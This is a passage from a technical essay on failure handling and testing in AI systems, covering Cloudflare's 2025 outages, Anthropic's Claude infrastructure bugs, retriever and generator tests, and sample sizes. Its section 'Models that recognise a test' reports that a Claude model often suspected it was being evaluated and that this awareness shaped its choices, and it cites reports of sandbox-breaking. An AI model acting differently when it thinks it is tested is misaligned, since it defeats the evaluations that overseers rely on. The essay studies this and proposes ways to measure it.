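But some components cannot skip a failed step and remain correct. *What Now?* (Brooker, 2025) gives the example of a database that keeps several copies of its data up to date by sending each copy a list of operations, such as "add 1 to *x*". A copy that cannot read an operation should stop, because if it skips the operation, its value of *x* will be wrong from then on, and every later calculation that uses *x* may be wrong as well.

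### One faulty file, two proxies

On 18 November 2025, a single fault caused both a crash and a degraded service on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and block attacks. Each request passes through a program called a proxy. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request came from a person or a program. The model needs a file that lists its features, which are the traits it uses to make the estimate. Cloudflare sends out a new version of this file every few minutes.

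*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change engineers made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy had reserved memory for at most 200, but the new file contained more than 200.

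Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and both received the file. The new proxy, written in Rust, crashed. Its code called `unwrap` on the output of a function that could return either a result or an error, and `unwrap` crashes the program if it gets an error. The old proxy kept running, but it failed to calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero.

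| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the file | Crashed and returned server errors | Kept running and scored all traffic zero |
| Sites that block bots by score | Visitors saw an error page | Many human visitors were treated as bots |
| Sites that do not use the score | Error pages wherever traffic depended on the bot module | No effect |
| Sign of trouble | A sharp rise in server errors | No server errors |

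The old proxy did less harm overall because it harmed only the sites that used the score. At 13:05, while still looking for the cause, Cloudflare's engineers switched two of the company's own services, the data store Workers KV and the login service Access, to an earlier version of the proxy. That version had the same problem, but the impact was smaller.

The harm from the old proxy was also harder to recognise. *Bot signals*, a Cloudflare help page from before the outage, explains that scores from 1 to 29 mean a request was certainly or probably automated, and scores from 30 to 99 mean it probably came from a person. Zero means Cloudflare did not compute a score, so a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks unscored visitors. The site's owner would see many blocked bots, which could easily look like a successful defence against an attack. If the proxy had returned "no score" in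 a separate field, owners could have decided in advance what to do with unscored visitors.

*When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026), a developer's account, describes a similar zero in a program that used a language model to score items for relevance. When the model's output was cut off early, a repair routine turned what was left into an object of the right type but with the wrong field names. The next program could not match any of the names, so it gave every item a score of zero. The user received an empty list, and the dashboard reported that nothing was relevant. Within days, the same kind of bug appeared in two other parts of the system without setting off an alarm.

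The Cloudflare outage has limits as an experiment. The company did not assign customers to the proxies at random, and Prince does not say how many people the sites wrongly blocked. More importantly, the old proxy's failure ended early because the new proxy's crash led engineers to the faulty file. Without that crash, the old proxy's failure might have lasted until enough site owners complained about missing visitors.

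Other Cloudflare services responded to the outage differently. Access refused new logins but let people who had already logged in continue, so nobody who failed to authenticate reached a protected application. A login service should do this, since letting everyone in would defeat its purpose. The email filter kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, because it had lost one of its sources of information about senders. Prince reports that this had no critical effect on customers.

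### Two hours from alarm to diagnosis

The new proxy failed visibly. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and people were investigating a minute later. But they were not confident of the cause until 13:37, and most traffic recovered only at 14:30, after they replaced the file.

The pattern of errors misled Cloudflare's staff. The company was updating its database machines gradually, and only the updated ones produced a bad file. A new file went out every five minutes and could be good or bad, so the whole network would recover and then fail again. Internal faults rarely behave like this, so the staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on another company's equipment, then went down too. This was a coincidence, but it made an attack seem more likely. The team also spent time trying to restore Workers KV,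 which was failing only because the proxy was.

The crash message did little to correct them, because it showed only that a thread had called `unwrap` on an error and left out the feature file and the limit of 200. A message such as "feature file rejected: more than 200 features" would probably have saved much of the two hours. The volume of errors also slowed down traffic, because Cloudflare's debugging systems automatically add information to each uncaught error and used a lot of processing power doing so. Gabrielson similarly warns that a program that writes a detailed log entry for each error works well only until errors become common.

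Diagnosis can be much faster. Cyber Security News reports that Google's engineers found the cause of the June 2025 outage within 10 minutes and deployed a switch to turn off the faulty code within 40. In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues examined 156 severe incidents on a large platform that runs language models. Automatic monitors detected 74% of them, but people still did most of the mitigation manually.

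### Fail stale, then open or closed

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. This time the old proxy returned errors and the new one worked. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, the company's report, explains that engineers had turned off an internal testing tool with a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule. The proxy skipped the rule as intended, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it try to read the results the rule would have produced, and it failed.

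The switch existed to make the network more reliable. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours kill switches but points out that every such feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. The incident also supports Gabrielson's warning about code that runs only in emergencies.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare published *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing both kinds of outage. It identifies two places where the proxy could have dealt with the November file. The code that read the file could have rejected it and used safe default values. If the bot module failed anyway, the core proxy could have let the traffic through with a neutral score.

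On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had finished the work. Its new rule is to fail stale where possible, keeping the last configuration known to work. If there is no usable old configuration, each product fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. If Bot Management received another unreadable file, it would keep the old one. Without an old one, it would fail open, letting visitors through.

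When a component that provides protection fails open, the system keeps running without that protection. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) described customers who routed their traffic around Cloudflare during the November outage to keep their sites available, and so lost Cloudflare's filters against attacks. Cloudflare said in its December report that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. That seems sensible, since a news site and a bank may reasonably make different choices.

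An old configuration also becomes less useful over time. Cloudflare updates its bot detector every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods, so a file from an hour ago is probably fine, but one from last month may not be. A component that fails stale should therefore report and limit the age of the configuration it uses. Failing stale can work well for short failures. Cloudflare says a similar practice, "serve stale", reduced the effects of a later failure in the internet's address system on users of its public lookup service.

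The largest change may be in how Cloudflare sends configurations to its network. It already released software in stages, starting with its own employees and then free customers, and reversed a release automatically if monitors detected trouble. Configuration changes skipped those stages and reached machines in hundreds of cities within seconds. A new system called Snapstone now releases them gradually. Cloudflare expects Snapstone would catch a repeat of the November fault while it affected only a small percentage of traffic.

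This protection depends on what the monitors measure. If they tracked only server errors, a file that crashed the new proxy would stop at the first stage, but a file that made the old proxy give everyone a bot score of zero would pass every stage and reach the whole network. To catch the second file, the monitors would also need to track something like the average bot score.

### Is robustness a matter of error handling?

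Cloudflare's post-mortem set off a long argument among programmers about `unwrap`, and Cloudflare has since banned the call outside tests and build scripts. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Robust Software Isn’t About Error Handling*, argues that the critics focused on the wrong problem. By the time the program reached `unwrap`, the file was already too long for the memory set aside for it. The code could have logged the problem and failed anyway, returned an error that had the same effect, or asked for more memory and perhaps caused a crash elsewhere. Since programmers will always make mistakes, the post recommends designing the system to survive the failure of any component. Engineers can test a new configuration on a small part of the network, isolate components from one another, and keep an independently written version in reserve.

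In a reply on the same page, someone who had run large systems argues that these measures fail too. Test environments always differ from the real one. Restarting components that failed under heavy load can increase the load. A backup system that nobody uses may have stopped working months ago. This person recommends preventing failures at every level, including by responding sensibly to a list that is one item too long, in the hope that at least one level will work.

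Another reply points out that Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change to the database gradually and so should have had a chance to stop it, but the proxies' failures never reached whatever was controlling the rollout. Monitoring the database alone would not have helped, because the database was working normally while the files it produced crashed another component.

The post is right that replacing a crash with an error message would have achieved little if the caller had no better response. But contrary to the post, finding a better response didn't require hindsight. The proxy had been working with an earlier file minutes before, and it could have kept using that file without knowing how the next one would be faulty. The post also dismisses the old proxy as a backup because it seemed to have the same bug. The old proxy did mishandle the same file, but it caused less damage, and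 the impact on two of Cloudflare's own services fell after engineers switched them to an earlier version of the proxy.

Brooker offers a better way to choose between crashing and continuing, by asking whether the same failure is likely to affect many machines at once. If one machine has a memory fault, crashing is simple and safe because other machines can take over. If every machine receives the same faulty file, crashing would leave none to take over, so each should reject the file and continue. The right response therefore depends on the whole system, and a programmer cannot choose it by looking at one line of code.

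### What slow detection costs

A simple model shows how much the comparison depends on detection. It assumes that a failure does the same harm every hour until someone repairs it:

total harm = harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to repair)

Paul and Nandy's incident collection gives average detection times of 12 minutes for crashes and 4.2 days, or 100.8 hours, for silent failures. If repair takes one hour in both cases, a crash does harm for 1.2 hours and a silent failure for 101.8. Silent degradation is cheaper only if

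harm per hour when degraded / harm per hour when stopped < 1.2 / 101.8 ≈ 1/85

Suppose the retailer loses $1,000 in staff time for every hour its question-answering system is down. A typical crash then costs $1,200. A silent fallback would be cheaper only if it did less than about $12 of harm an hour, and a single wrong revenue figure in a purchasing decision could easily do more.

The threshold changes a great deal with the repair time, because a long repair adds to both totals:

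| Time to repair | Silent degradation is cheaper if its hourly harm is below |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1/275 of the outage's |
| 1 hour | 1/85 |
| 3 hours, roughly as in Cloudflare's November outage | 1/32 |
| 1 day | 1/5 |

The result also depends on how quickly someone notices the degradation. If a degraded service does a tenth of an outage's harm per hour and repair takes an hour, degrading does less total harm than stopping as long as someone notices within 11 hours. If the component reports the degradation and someone responds as quickly as they would to a crash, both failures last equally long, so degrading does less total harm whenever it does less harm per hour.

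However, reports can go unread, as when the fallback in Wu's assistant logged its own activation and then ran for five days. Suppose people respond to nine reports in ten within 12 minutes but miss the tenth, so that failure lasts as long as a silent one. The average duration is then 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 101.8, or about 11.3 hours, and the threshold is about 1/9, so even a few missed reports remove much of the advantage.

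The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. Harm is rarely constant over time. A stored sales total may be almost right for an hour and badly wrong by the end of the quarter. A decision based on a wrong figure can also keep doing harm after the tool is working again. Outages also have after-effects. When Cloudflare restored its service in November, a backlog of login attempts overloaded its dashboard for most of another hour. The model also assumes that degraded service does less harm per hour than stopping, but Amazon's fallback did far more.

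Stopping has another disadvantage if the component stops when nothing is wrong. The gate in the earlier example blocks 199 good answers to catch 37 bad ones, which causes many small outages that the model does not include.

The detection times are uncertain too. Paul and Nandy measured crashes and silent failures in different incidents, so their figures do not show how long the same fault would have lasted under each policy. A few very long failures may have raised the average to 4.2 days, although it omits any failures that nobody discovered. The figure of 1/85 therefore suggests that the threshold is very low, but it is not a precise limit.

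### Continuing and reporting are separate choices

Much of the disagreement about graceful degradation comes from treating two decisions as one. A designer chooses whether a component continues after a fault and whether it reports the fault. Cloudflare's new proxy stopped and reported, while its old proxy continued and did not report, so comparing them mixes the effects of both choices. Under Cloudflare's planned redesign, the system logs the error and keeps serving traffic, a combination that neither proxy had.

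The cost model helps to separate the decisions. Reporting shortens the time to detection whether or not the component continues, so it is worth doing unless the reports cost more in attention than they save. Continuing changes the harm per hour. It is right if the reduced result is still useful, does less harm than no result, and puts no dangerous load on other components. For the retailer's sales tool, the four combinations look like this:

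| Choice | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and report | A reduced result is useful if people know its limits | The tool returns last month's total with its date and alerts an engineer |
| Stop and report | A reduced result would mislead, or the caller has a better option | The tool has read half the rows and returns an error so that the caller can retry |
| Continue without telling the user | The substitute is just as good | A second copy of the sales file supplies the same rows |
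| Stop without a report | The component cannot trust its own messages, and something else is watching it | A corrupted tool halts, and an independent monitor notices that its signals have stopped |

An operator needs to know about a substitute even when the user doesn't. If the first copy of the sales file has failed and nobody repairs it, the system has no spare when the second copy fails. Gabrielson's teams apply the same principle to retries. A single retry is routine, but they measure the overall rate and set an alarm for when retries become frequent.

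The failure report must also reach whatever uses the result, which in a compound AI system is often a language model. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a faulty tool result as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials with a visible fault, such as a timeout or a missing tool, but in only 58.8% of 374 trials in which the tool silently returned corrupted data. The type of visible fault made almost no difference. If the sales tool returns an old total, it should therefore put the warning in the same reply as the number, because an alert that only reaches an engineer's dashboard will not stop the model from presenting the old total as current.

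If a component cannot reliably report that it is degraded, the designer should usually make it stop. An employee who gets no answer will probably look for the figure elsewhere or complain, and either is better than relying on a wrong figure for four days. The exception is a service that people need at all times, like the airport's flight information. For such a service, the designer should build the missing alert before relying on the fallback.

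## Testing a module in isolation

An engineer can rely on a component's error reports only after making the component fail and seeing a report arrive. Real faults are too rare and unpredictable for this, so engineers test each component by itself, with inputs they control. A test of ordinary code compares the output with the one right answer, but a language model can word a correct answer in many ways and may give a wrong one on the next run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that this variation also makes failures hard to reproduce, because current testing tools offer little help in replaying the random choices behind them.

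Much of an AI system is ordinary code that can be tested with conventional methods, although the language model needs different ones. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) lists conventional tests for an agent's memory, tools and knowledge base. For example, a test can write a record and read it back, or check whether one user can open another user's memory.

### Specifications and stand-ins

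Designers first have to decide what counts as a failure. Since they can't list every acceptable answer, they can write down conditions that any acceptable answer must meet. In the retailer's system, the language model is the generator, the component that writes an answer from the passages and sales rows it receives. Its specification might require every total to equal the sum of those rows and every answer to name its source. The specification should also list when the generator must decline to answer, so that testers can tell a correct refusal from an unhelpful one.

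Next, engineers replace the component's neighbours with stand-ins, small programs that return fixed data. If a stand-in supplies the right rows and the generator still gives the wrong total, the fault is in the generator. Engineers can also replace the model with a stand-in to test the code around it. STORM's topic check, which treated a lower-case "no" as approval, would have failed a test in which a stand-in returned "no". Such a test costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time.

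With the real model in place, engineers can reduce the variation but often can't remove it. Many models have a "temperature" setting that can make them pick the most probable word at each step, but others don't offer one. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, had to use GPT-5-mini's default settings because OpenAI does not let users change the temperature of its GPT-5 reasoning models. When engineers can't change the temperature, they can keep the inputs the same, run each test many times, and record the model version and full output of every run.

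### Relations between outputs

Even without knowing the right answer to a question, a tester may know how the answer should change when the input changes. Metamorphic testing uses this knowledge. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication between inputs and outputs:

R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ R_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

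A test can detect errors without a list of correct answers by checking whether two related inputs produce outputs with the required relationship. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original input and "entailment" for a paraphrase of it. The answers should have been the same, so at least one was wrong.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old. On average, 18% of the tests failed. They examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors. Relations about language often cause false alarms, because a rewording meant to preserve the meaning can change it. Relations about numbers are safer, since shuffling a list of sales, for example, never changes the total.

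A metamorphic test also misses errors that affect both outputs equally. If the generator labels every total as euros instead of dollars, its answers will still agree. Engineers therefore also need some test cases with known answers.

### Testing the retriever

The retriever can be tested without the generator, using a fixed collection of the retailer's documents. Staff could write 200 realistic questions and mark the passage that answers each one. The basic measure is the share of questions for which the marked passage is among the five that the retriever returns. Further tests change the documents or the question, or give the retriever something it can't use:

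| Change or input | Required result |
|---|---|
| Reword the question | The marked passage is still in the top five |
| Add 1,000 unrelated documents | The marked passage is still in the top five |
| Replace the refund policy with a new version | Only the new version comes back |
| Delete the refund policy | "No relevant passage" |
| Send an empty or overlong question | BAD_REQUEST |
| Load an index built with a different embedding model | A version error |
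| Remove permission to read the index | NO_ACCESS, not an empty list |

A typical retriever fails the deletion test because it returns the nearest passages even when they are irrelevant. To pass, it needs a minimum similarity score, which designers must set by weighing the risk of missing relevant passages against the risk of returning irrelevant ones. The permission test checks for the ambiguity that prolonged Wu's 60-day backup failure, in which an unreadable disk looked the same as an empty one.

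Retrieval can also depend on details unrelated to the content. Before indexing, a program cuts each document into passages, usually of a fixed length. Kim and colleagues moved the cuts without changing any text. Before the change, their system correctly answered a question about a significant obstacle in a runner's marathon training with "a minor ankle sprain". Afterward, it retrieved a different passage and answered that the runner had struggled to fit training around a full-time job. Their system retrieved only one passage per question, so it was probably more sensitive to the cuts than a system that retrieves five.

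Researchers split passages in half at two different points in the system to find out which component was at fault. On one set of financial questions, splitting the passages before indexing caused failures in 14.7% of cases. Splitting them after retrieval, so that the generator received the same text in smaller pieces, caused failures in only 2.0%. Most of the harm therefore came from the retriever finding the wrong text, which a better language model would not have fixed.

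### Testing the generator

Tests of the generator replace both the retriever and the sales tool with stand-ins. The test data should be invented, because if a test uses well-known facts, the model may answer from memory and pass without reading the passages. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only questions that the model got wrong without documents and right with them, in ten trials out of ten.

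The retailer's tests might include these:

| What the stand-ins supply | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Rows that add up to $48,750 | $48,750, with the source file |
| The same rows in a different order | $48,750 |
| The same rows with one sale raised by $100 | $48,850 |
| The same rows and an irrelevant passage | $48,750 |
| Passages that don't contain the answer | The generator declines |
| An INCOMPLETE_READ error | The figure is unavailable, with the reason |
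| 410 rows, a header count of 820 and a success status | The data are incomplete, with no total |

In pseudocode, the test with the changed sale looks like this:

```
test raised_sale:
    rows   = fixed_sales_rows()
    before = generator("What was total revenue?", rows)
    rows[17].amount += 100
    after  = generator("What was total revenue?", rows)
    require after.total - before.total == 100
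```

A component needs both tests that require an answer and tests that require a refusal, or it could pass by always doing the same thing. Kim and colleagues' scheme automatically scores a refusal as correct when the change alters the evidence needed for the answer, and as a failure when it does not. A generator that declined everything would pass every test that requires a refusal but fail every test that requires an answer.

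Their generator handled typing errors and stray fragments of code well but contradictions badly. Adding a false statement to the retrieved text broke the expected relation in 18% to 27% of cases, depending on the dataset. Two of their examples show that the right response is hard to specify. In one, the generator repeated its original answer despite an added false statement about a yoga studio, which they counted as a failure because the answer should have reflected the new evidence. They also counted it as a failure when a stronger model's answer reflected a false statement about an app, because the answer was now untrue. A generator cannot determine which of two contradictory passages is false. The retailer's specification could avoid the problem by requiring the generator to report that its sources conflict.

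A program can check a total exactly, but checking prose usually requires a person or another language model. In Kim and colleagues' study, a model acting as judge agreed with two human reviewers 93% to 95% of the time. When it judged each of 100 cases five times, it gave the same verdict all five times in 94 of them. Another automatic tester, *RAG-TESTER* (2026), ran 72,000 tests on complete retrieval systems and reported 21,633 failures with a precision of 80.6%, which means about one reported failure in five is a false alarm.

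Comparing two answers still seems to work better than scoring each answer alone. On questions about invented people and places, Kim and colleagues' method caught 89% of wrong answers, and 96% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The best of four scores from RAGAS, a popular evaluation tool, caught 64%, and 51% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The test favours their method somewhat, because they included only questions that the system had answered correctly before the change.

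### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the generator passes a test 20 times in a row. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 95% confidence, twenty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,750 if the plan allows for one.

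These trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating the same question doesn't fully meet these requirements, because some questions are much harder than others. In the ThinkingBox experiment, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs and completed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts. If every run had independently had a 66.5% chance of success, the model would probably not have completed even one task all 20 times. So if the retailer asks 300 questions ten times each, it learns a lot about those questions but may learn little more about others than it would from 300 trials. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting both the average success rate and how often all *k* repetitions of a task succeed, since a user who asks the same thing every day needs it to work every time.

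Engineers more often want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. To distinguish accuracy *p*₁ from *p*₂, the number of cases for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 90% and 87%, this gives

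*n* = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

With only 100 cases for each version, the test would detect the three-point drop about one time in ten. Smaller differences require many more cases, with about 14,700 per version needed to tell 90% from 89%.

Running the old and new versions on the same cases can considerably reduce the number of cases needed, because hard questions then affect both equally. Suppose the new version gets 5% of cases wrong that the old one got right, and gets 2% right that the old one got wrong. The new version is then three points worse overall, and about 600 shared cases are enough to detect the difference.

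A test that runs after every change needs a pass mark that allows for chance. If a generator succeeds 99% of the time and the test requires 20 successes out of 20, the test will fail 18% of the time even when nothing is wrong, and engineers will soon ignore it. For a generator that should succeed 95% of the time, they could run 100 cases and raise an alarm at ten or more failures. About 3% of runs would then raise a false alarm, but if the success rate fell to 90%, a single run would detect the fall only 55% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for agents, therefore attaches confidence intervals to its results, and cites research showing that evaluations based on single runs are unreliable.

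The grader's errors also limit how low a failure rate a test can show. If a grader wrongly fails one good answer in 50, even a perfect generator will appear to fail 2% of the time. Running more trials with that grader alone could not show a failure rate below 0.1%. Supporting a claim of a very low failure rate requires exact checks, such as comparing totals, or human review of the reported failures.

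### Three bugs that Claude's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the infrastructure around Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of their answers. Users began to complain in early August, but the company didn't open an investigation until late that month. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting.

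The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system shared work between servers sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people received poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing rules on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on all platforms two weeks later.

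The second bug corrupted the text. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers that used TPUs, Google's chips for AI. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token (a word or word fragment) that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got a reply with a Thai greeting in the middle, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

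An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug. To choose each token, Claude's software first finds the most probable candidates. On TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, without knowing that it also concealed a fault in a faster, approximate method of finding the top candidates. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and later for two other models that it might have affected. It then switched to the exact method, which was no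 longer much slower.

The evaluations missed the routing error partly because they used too few questions. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of test questions right and every misrouted request produces a wrong answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, accuracy falls to 89.3%. By the formula above, detecting this drop would take about 28,000 questions per version. The real effect was smaller, since Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that did not run on the live system could not have detected the error, because its requests would not have gone through the faulty routing.

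Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and by planning to run them continuously on its live systems. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints, because its privacy rules had kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. Mike Hearn, a software developer whose comment appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, thought this relied too heavily on evaluations and was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests".

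Hearn has a good point, because each faulty part had a right answer that a program could check. A test of the router could send a short request and check which group of servers received it. A test of the approximate method could compare its candidates with the exact ones at many batch sizes. Neither test would need thousands of graded answers. But the compiler fault depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty code, so a test of that code alone might have passed. Unit tests also failed to catch the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning in 2026. Anthropic's continuous evaluations are therefore useful alongside direct tests, but a poor substitute for them.

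### Causing faults on purpose

Ordinary test cases rarely exercise the code that handles failures. Fault injection exercises it by making a stand-in fail deliberately. The sales stand-in can time out, drop the connection halfway, return text instead of numbers, or send an empty reply with a success status. The test then checks whether the component under test reports the problem.

Pan and colleagues compare this to accelerated testing, in which engineers put a part under unusual stress to see in days how it would fail over years. For AI systems, they describe speeding up failures by running more tasks, supplying worse data, and making the surroundings less reliable. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the retailer's file read breaks off once in 10,000 requests. If engineers inject 300 broken reads and the generator reports all of them, they can be 95% confident that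 it mishandles fewer than 1% of broken reads. At that confidence, broken reads cause wrong answers in fewer than one in a million requests. Showing the same thing with ordinary requests would take about 3 million trials. The calculation depends on knowing how often the fault occurs, and it covers only faults that resemble the injected ones.

Mutation testing examines the tests instead. A tool makes a small deliberate error in the component, such as deleting a line or changing "equals" to "is at least", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they don't cover that part of the code. Engineers can do the same to a prompt. If they delete the instruction to decline when the passages lack the answer and no test fails, either the tests never check for this or the model didn't need the instruction. With a language model, one failed run may be chance, so engineers have to compare success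 rates before and after the deletion, using the sample sizes above. *AgentAssay* includes mutation testing for this kind of variable output.

Sabotage validation applies the same idea to a single check or alarm. In Wu's system, developers must break whatever a new check protects, see the check fail, and undo the damage. For the retailer's row count, an engineer would cut a copy of the sales file in half and confirm that the tool returned INCOMPLETE_READ.

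Wu used sabotage to discover the 67 checks, belonging to 21 of the system's 90 rules, that had run empty code for months. Sabotage also exposed checks that could never fail because they searched the system's files for a certain piece of text and found it in their own source code. Reading the results could not have revealed either problem, because a check that does nothing produces the same output as one that finds nothing wrong.

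Wu later sabotaged the system's code in 16 ways. Ten recreated known incidents, and six tested suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16, but only after the developers added more checks in response to the first attempt.

Success in such exercises doesn't mean that the checks will catch the next new problem. In Wu's audit of 15 incidents, existing checks would have fully prevented none and given a partial warning of two. The developers judged that later checks would block 13 from recurring, though that figure includes incidents the new checks would only partly block. The difference is still large, because most of the incidents involved a kind of fault that nobody had thought of, and sabotage proves only that a check detects the fault its author had in mind.

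### When the test data repeat the mistake

A stand-in behaves the way its author believes the real component does. If the author is wrong, the component and its tests can share the same mistake about the real system, and the tests will still pass. Wu's missing registry file went unnoticed for this reason. In another of Wu's cases, the developers tested some code with a heading format that the real calling program never used. All 12 tests passed, but the live system sent its owner three messages instead of four.

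Invented documents may also be too tidy. *RAG-TESTER* found substantially more failures with real PDF files than with documents generated for the test. But the test still needs facts that a model can't have memorised, so the retailer could take real files, with their broken tables and scanned pages, and change the names and figures.

Engineers can save replies from the real sales tool, including its errors, and have the stand-in return them. They can also run the same contract tests on the stand-in and the real tool every night. If the real tool starts returning dates in a new format, it will fail a test that the stand-in still passes, and the engineers will know the stand-in is out of date.

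### When the evidence expires

A test result applies to the configuration that engineers tested. Pan and colleagues argue that engineers must retest the affected parts after any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. The same is true when documents change, since a retriever that worked with last year's policies may confuse them with this year's.

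Even an apparent upgrade can introduce errors. Kim and colleagues replaced a small embedding model with a larger one from the same company. On one set of financial questions, no previously correct answer became wrong, but on another, 13.6% did. These figures don't count questions answered correctly only with the larger model, so the change may have been an improvement overall. But testing on the first set alone would have missed the new errors on the second.

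Running the full test set after every change is often too expensive, particularly if each comparison needs 1,770 cases. A reasonable compromise is to run the exact tests and a small sample of the graded ones after every change, and the full set before a release. If a provider can change a model without renaming it, the small sample should also be run every day.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found many signs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings from December 2026.

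A model can consider this possibility and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% does not measure changed behaviour. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

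These evaluations mostly look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, where a model has an obvious reason to act differently under observation. Recognising a test probably matters much less when a model adds up sales figures, but it could matter more if the test contains planted faults. A model that notices an artificial shop name and a suspiciously round number of rows may look for a trap and report the missing data, then overlook the same gap in an ordinary request.

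Engineers can make this less likely by building tests from recorded requests and changing only the part they want to test. They can also measure the effect by adapting the method of OpenAI's paired coding tasks, which kept the code identical and changed only its apparent purpose. The retailer could give the generator the same broken sales data in two forms, one that looks like a test and one copied from a normal working day, and compare how often it reports the missing rows. If the rates differ, the rate from the realistic version better indicates what employees will see.

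## Why modules that pass their own tests fail together

Suppose a system has ten components that work in sequence, and each gives the right output in 95% of its tests. If their failures are independent and nothing repairs them, the chain gives the right result about 60% of the time:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

To reach 95% overall, each component would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

The result changes a lot if failures are not independent. The chain could succeed 95% of the time if every component failed on the same difficult questions, but it would succeed only 50% of the time if no two components failed on the same question. Separate tests cannot narrow this range, because they do not show which failures coincide.

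A chain also succeeds more often when its components can repair their own failures. If each component detects half of its failures and retries those once, with a 95% chance of success, its success rate rises to 97.4% and the chain's rises to 77%. If each component detects all its failures, the chain succeeds 97.5% of the time. Detecting errors early therefore raises the success rate of a long chain far more than that of a single component.

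### Test inputs and real inputs

The calculation has a more serious problem than independence. For two components, A and B, the exact formula is

P(both right) = P(A right) × P(B right, given that A is right)

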